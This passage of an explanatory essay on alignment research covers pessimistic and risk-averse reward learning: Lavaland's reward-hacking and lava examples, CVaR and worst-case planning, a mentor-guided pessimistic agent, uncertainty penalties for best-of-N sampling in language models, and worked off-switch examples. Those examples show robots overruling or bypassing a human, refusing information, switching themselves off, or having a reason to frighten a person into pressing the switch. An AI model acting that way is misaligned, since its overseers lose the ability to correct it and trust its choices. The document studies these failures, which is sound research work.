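| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Alice chose the lava weight without having seen any lava |
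| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each square, with no lava indicator | Alice fitted the proxy to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target |
| Classified terrain | The output of a classifier that knows only dirt, grass and target | The classifier can mistake lava for the target |

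In the last two versions, Alice valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at -0.2. The baseline was a robot that maximised the proxy as written, and the measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

When each terrain had its own indicator, the robot reliably avoided lava and entered the deceptive squares less often than the baseline did. The results were much the same with raw observations, although nothing in the robot's input stood for lava. The classified version was much harder for every robot, because the classifier had often discarded the evidence that a square was unusual before the robot could reason about it.

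These results show that the posterior and the planning rule work together, but not how much each contributed, because the baseline had neither. Testing a robot with the posterior and an ordinary planner would have separated their effects, though the theory predicts that such a robot would treat lava as harmless on average. The researchers also chose their planning rule after trying several on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, which probably improved its results on those versions.

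A later system uses a simpler rule in a more realistic setting. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) had a robot learn terrain weights from a few demonstrated routes. If the robot is sufficiently uncertain about a terrain's weight, it uses the lowest value it considers possible, and otherwise it uses the average. In a simulated 3-D village, it avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three tests and spent less time on it than related methods in all three. The rule is crude, but the robot settles on one reward function before it sets out, so people can inspect the function first and the robot doesn't have to plan with many at once.

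### Rewards need a reference point

A technical problem with worst-case planning is that adding the same θ-dependent amount to the reward of every option can reverse the robot's choice. This addition would not change the choice of a robot that maximises average reward.

So far, the garage robot has assigned switching off a value of 0. Suppose its designer assigns 0 to a cleared shelf instead. Clearing the boxes is still 10 better than leaving them if they are clutter, and 50 worse if the human treasures them.

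| What counts as 0 | Option | Boxes are clutter | She treasures them | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Throw out the boxes | 10 | -50 | -50 |
| Switching off | Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A cleared shelf | Throw out the boxes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A cleared shelf | Switch off | -10 | 50 | -10 |

With the same belief about the human, the robot switches itself off under the first convention and throws out the boxes under the second. It throws them out because the worst outcome it considers possible under the second convention is leaving clutter on a shelf.

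*Inverse Reward Design* compares three reference points: the state the robot starts in, the average of what it would have experienced in training, and a measure of how much reward is available on the map. The starting state gives the most intuitive kind of caution, because a very uncertain robot stays where it is. Training experience worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps usually offered a route much like the training ones. But a garage robot that learned its job by clearing shelves could take a cleared shelf as its reference point. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation, so a person has to decide in advance what counts as playing safe.

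### Averaging over the bad cases

A worst-case planner also ignores how likely the worst case is. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) object that such a robot will avoid any new patch of red flooring in case it is lava, and that a self-driving car that plans this way might never merge onto a busy motorway. They want designers to be able to adjust a robot's caution, so that a car slows down for an unfamiliar object while a vacuum cleaner carries on across an unfamiliar carpet.

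They use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages over the worst few per cent of cases. For the worst 20%, the formula is

CVaR = max over σ of [σ - E[max(σ - X, 0)] / 0.2],

where X is the option's value and σ is a cut-off between bad and acceptable cases. For throwing out the boxes, the best cut-off is 10, and the result is

10 - (0.1 × 60) / 0.2 = -20.

In half of the worst 20% of cases, the human treasures the boxes (-50), and in the other half they are clutter (+10), so the average is -20. Averaging over all cases would give the ordinary mean of 4, and averaging over the worst 10% or less would give the worst case of -50.

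An older measure, value at risk, uses only the value at the cut-off. At the same level, throwing out the boxes scores +10, because the treasured boxes lie beyond the cut-off and don't affect it. Value at risk is therefore unsuitable for rare disasters, and it is also hard to optimise. For CVaR, a computer can find the best plan efficiently when the task is a small, fully known Markov decision process.

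Brown and colleagues then let the designer mix CVaR with the ordinary average. With equal weights, throwing out the boxes scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (-20) = -8, so the robot leaves them alone. It would throw them out only if the average had more than five-sixths of the weight. Brown and colleagues report better average performance and better protection against bad cases than earlier methods that used only one extreme. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the same objective to tasks with continuous movement, where the robot doesn't know in advance what its actions will do.

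### A pessimist with a mentor

These planners are pessimistic about the reward of options they already understand. Michael Cohen, who posts on the Alignment Forum as michaelcohen, and Marcus Hutter designed an idealised agent that is pessimistic about everything it doesn't know, including how the world works. It has a mentor, who may be a human, and at each step it decides whether to act or let the mentor choose:

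1. It ranks its possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward in whichever of these models is least favourable to that plan.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn.
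4. If this exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if its own plan has a worst-case value of zero, the mentor chooses. Otherwise it follows its plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or know that it is bad.

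The proof uses a hypothetical world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. Before the event, the agent would observe the same things in both worlds. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering the hypothetical world possible, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses a different plan or asks the mentor. Disabling an off switch could be such an event, provided that nobody has done it before and the agent's models are rich enough to detect it.

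The pessimism this requires can be extreme. The probability that the agent breaks precedent is at most (1 - b)/m, where b is the share of belief it covers and m is the initial probability of the hypothetical world. If m is 0.001, b must be at least 99.999% to keep the bound to 1%. At b = 95%, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing for that event. The theorem also covers only actions that cause the event immediately. Starting a chain of events that leads to it later counts as a different event, which may be too complex for the agent's models to recognise.

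Cohen concedes that the agent is intractable and that, at a safe level of pessimism, it might never become much better than a human. Commenting on michaelcohen's post, Shah agrees that avoiding drastic actions in new situations would prevent the worst outcomes. But he doubts that a method with no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

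### Penalising uncertain rewards in language models

Researchers have used a modest form of pessimism to improve language models. In "best-of-N" sampling, a model writes N answers to a question, a learned reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. As N grows, the quality of the chosen answer first rises and then often falls, because larger samples are more likely to include odd answers that the reward model overrates.

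Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unusual answers. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike its training answers, so they use its error as the penalty. They test this with a small Llama model on three sets of questions, generating up to 512 answers per question. Each table entry gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

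| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the only set used to train the small network. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so the penalty's success there is weak evidence for combining typicality with the reward model. Because the questions had definite right answers, the study tests whether pessimism protects against a faulty score, not whether it makes a system careful about what people value.

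Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of handling uncertain rewards come from one formula. They replace an uncertain reward r with

-c log E[exp(-r/c)],

where a smaller c means more pessimism. When c is very large, this is the average reward, and as c approaches zero, it becomes the worst case. If the belief about r is a normal distribution, it is the average minus a penalty of σ²/(2c), where σ² is the variance.

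The shortcut can be badly wrong for other beliefs. With c = 1, the full formula gives throwing out the boxes a value of about -47.7, but the variance penalty gives it 4 - 324/2 = -158, far below the worst possible outcome. Hahami and colleagues warn about this in their purely theoretical paper, and stress that no such rule can help unless the estimated uncertainty tracks the real errors. They cite earlier work in which taking the lowest score from several reward models did worse than taking the average, because there were too few models or they made similar mistakes.

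### Lost opportunities and missing features

All these methods make the robot give up unfamiliar good things along with unfamiliar bad ones. If the strange terrain on the direct route had been worth +10 a square, the cautious robot's detour would have earned 12, compared with 36 for the direct route. *Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a giant pot of gold, which its robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids lava. A worst-case planner avoids the gold if it is harmful under even one sampled reward function, however improbable the danger is. In a world full of new things, such a robot may do nothing.

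Caution also can't protect against a danger that the robot's model can't represent. In the classified version of Lavaland, a square that the classifier labels as the target looks familiar, so the robot isn't uncertain about it. The researchers add that if the robot recorded only the red, green and blue values of the terrain's colour, probably no reward function it could represent would be close to the true one. The reward functions it sampled would then be wrong in the same way, and even the worst of them could be far too optimistic.

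The garage robot with a sign error has this problem too. The worst result it considers possible from throwing out the boxes is +10, so it would throw them out without asking even if it were extremely pessimistic.

### Whether a cautious robot still waits

We might hope that a risk-averse robot would be especially willing to ask. *Inverse Reward Design* doesn't model an off switch, but its planning rule is easy to apply to the garage example. The figures below are calculations for that example, not published results.

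Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability ε. If the robot waits and the boxes are clutter, the average payoff is 10(1 - ε), because she sometimes stops it for no reason. If she treasures them, it is -50ε, because she sometimes lets it go ahead. The robot's attitude to risk determines how it combines these two values. (Her mistakes are chance events, not epistemic risk, so the robot averages over them.)

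| What the robot maximises | Act at once | Switch off | Wait | Waits if ε is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 4 | 0 | 9 - 14ε | 0.357 | Acts at once |
| Average over the worst 60% | 0 | 0 | 8.3 - 16.7ε | 0.5 | Either alternative |
| Average over the worst 20% | -20 | 0 | 5 - 30ε | 0.167 | Switches off |
| Worst case | -50 | 0 | -50ε | Never strictly prefers waiting | Switches off |

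A little risk aversion makes the robot defer more. The risk-neutral robot bypasses people who err more than 35.7% of the time, while the robot that averages over the worst 60% of outcomes waits for anyone who errs less than half the time. With more risk aversion, the robot switches itself off to avoid the human's mistakes. The robot that averages over the worst 20% does so if she errs more than one time in six. The worst-case planner does so if there is any chance that she will err, and even with a perfect human it is indifferent between asking her and shutting down.

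Switching from the overall average to the average of the worst 20% has the same effect here as raising the probability that she treasures the boxes from 0.1 to 0.5. Brown and colleagues say planners for risky applications typically average over the worst 10% or less, which in the garage is the same as planning for the worst case.

A robot that shuts down too readily is much less alarming than one that disables its switch, but it has a reason to cause its own shutdown, an incentive Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out. The worst-20% planner assigns a value of -1 to waiting for a human who errs 20% of the time. If it couldn't switch itself off directly, it would have a reason to manipulate her by frightening her into pressing the switch, because shutdown is worth 0 whatever she thinks of the boxes. The planner also does no useful work, whereas a risk-neutral robot that waited for the same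 human would earn 6.2 per shelf.

The choice of reference point can reverse the failure. If a cleared shelf counts as 0, the worst-case planner values acting at 0 and waiting at -10ε, because the worst case is that the human wrongly stops it from removing clutter. The planner then bypasses her if there is any chance that she will err, so a designer who adds worst-case planning for safety could get a robot that never asks.

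Nor does risk aversion keep the robot deferential as it learns. The table shows what happens to the worst-20% planner, with switching off counted as 0 again:

| Probability that she treasures the boxes | Waits if ε is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | Switches off |
| 0.033 | 0.5 | Either alternative |
| 0.01 | 0.208 | Acts at once |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | Acts at once |

If the human errs 20% of the time, this robot first switches itself off, then waits for her, and finally overrules her. It defers for longer than a risk-neutral robot, which would already bypass her at a probability of 0.01. A worst-case planner would never overrule her while it assigned any probability to her treasuring the boxes, but it would also keep switching itself off.

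### Neth's two arguments

Neth's two objections to the off-switch theorem help to explain these results. The first is that an AI agent might not value learning, and the second is that it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

The first argument drops the assumption that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. One alternative, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility, lets an agent give extra weight to an option's worst consequences. Another represents an agent's belief by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Neth points out that people might want AI agents to have such attitudes, because many people have them. But such agents sometimes refuse free information, because they give special weight to the possibility that it will mislead them.

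The worst-20% planner shows how this can happen. Suppose it can listen to the human and then make its own decision, and she errs 20% of the time:

- If she says yes, the probability that she treasures the boxes falls from 0.1 to 0.027. Throwing them out then scores about 1.9 on average over the worst 20% of cases, so the robot would do it.
- If she says no, the probability rises to 0.31. The worst 20% now consists entirely of cases where she treasures them, so the robot would switch off.

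If the robot listened, it would therefore do exactly what she said. Before hearing her, however, it values that plan at 5 - 30 × 0.2 = -1, because she might say yes by mistake. Switching off without listening is worth 0, so the robot does that rather than risk hearing a yes that it would act on.

This reason to refuse disappears if the human never errs, because waiting is then at least as good as either alternative in every case. Risk-weighted utility, CVaR and worst-case planning all rank such an option at least as high as the alternatives, so a robot doesn't have to maximise expected utility to accept it. Unusual attitudes to risk therefore threaten deference only if the human might err. Uncertainty about updating threatens it only if the robot makes its own decision after hearing her, which the original game doesn't allow. Neth discusses the difference between the two versions of the game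 in a note, but doesn't emphasise in the main argument how much depends on it.

(A robot that subtracts a large enough variance penalty is an exception. Waiting for an unerring human pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which has a mean of 9 and a variance of 9. If the robot subtracts 1.25 times the variance, it values waiting at -2.25 and switches itself off, even though waiting could never have done worse. This is a flaw in the rule and gives no reason to distrust the human.)

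Neth's second argument keeps expected utility and drops the unerring human. Rob, the assistant who is 90% confident that Alice wants the expensive hotel, values booking it at once at 40. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking her is worth

0.9(1 - ε) × 45 - 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 - 41ε,

so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. This is the same kind of limit as the garage robot's 35.7%. It is much lower because Rob thinks a mistaken booking would do little harm.

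A designer can't easily remove the problem by making Rob trust Alice completely. People lie about their preferences, deceive themselves and give misleading answers for strategic reasons. An AI that thought this impossible would do badly at tasks that require understanding people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Once the AI allows for these possibilities, its decision to defer depends on its prior. Neth thinks a good prior over human preferences is probably as hard to write down as a good reward function, and assistance games were supposed to spare designers from writing a reward function.

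In Neth's high-stakes example, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. It is fairly confident that people would accept this and goes ahead without asking. An enormous possible harm usually gives a robot a strong reason to wait, but here a mistaken veto would also forfeit an enormous expected benefit. If people gave the wrong answer 2% of the time, the AI would bypass them whenever the expected harm was less than about a fiftieth of the expected benefit. A good plan could meet that condition, and so could a bad one whose harm the AI had underestimated.

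Both arguments show that deference is not guaranteed. They provide less evidence about how often a real system would fail to defer, and the 1.2% and 35.7% limits show how much this varies between ordinary cases. Neth replies that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible, so those who expect failures to be rare should explain why.

### Pessimism about acting but not about asking

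A cautious robot stops asking the human because it is as pessimistic about the human's answer as it is about its own actions. Cohen and Hutter's agent applies worst-case reasoning only to its own plan, and judges the mentor by a model drawn at random from its beliefs.

A garage robot built on this pattern would give acting at once a worst-case value of -50, so its own best plan would be to switch off, which is worth 0. It would then draw a hypothesis about the boxes. Nine times in ten it would draw "clutter", under which asking a human who errs 20% of the time is worth 8, so it would ask her, leaving aside the random margin. The rest of the time it would draw "treasured", under which asking is worth -10, and switch off. It would earn 0.9 × 6.2 ≈ 5.6 per shelf on average and never throw out the boxes without permission.

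This is a rule the designer adds, much like Nayebi's separate objective for deference. It doesn't follow from the shared payoff or from any single attitude to risk. It would also let the human's own mistakes destroy treasured boxes on about 2% of the shelves. Other researchers want to combine caution with questions. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, describes systems that hedge between possible rewards and ask for more human input when they are too uncertain to know what to do. *Inverse Reward Design* ends by proposing follow-up questions to the designer, which would let its robot find out whether the strange thing was lava or gold.
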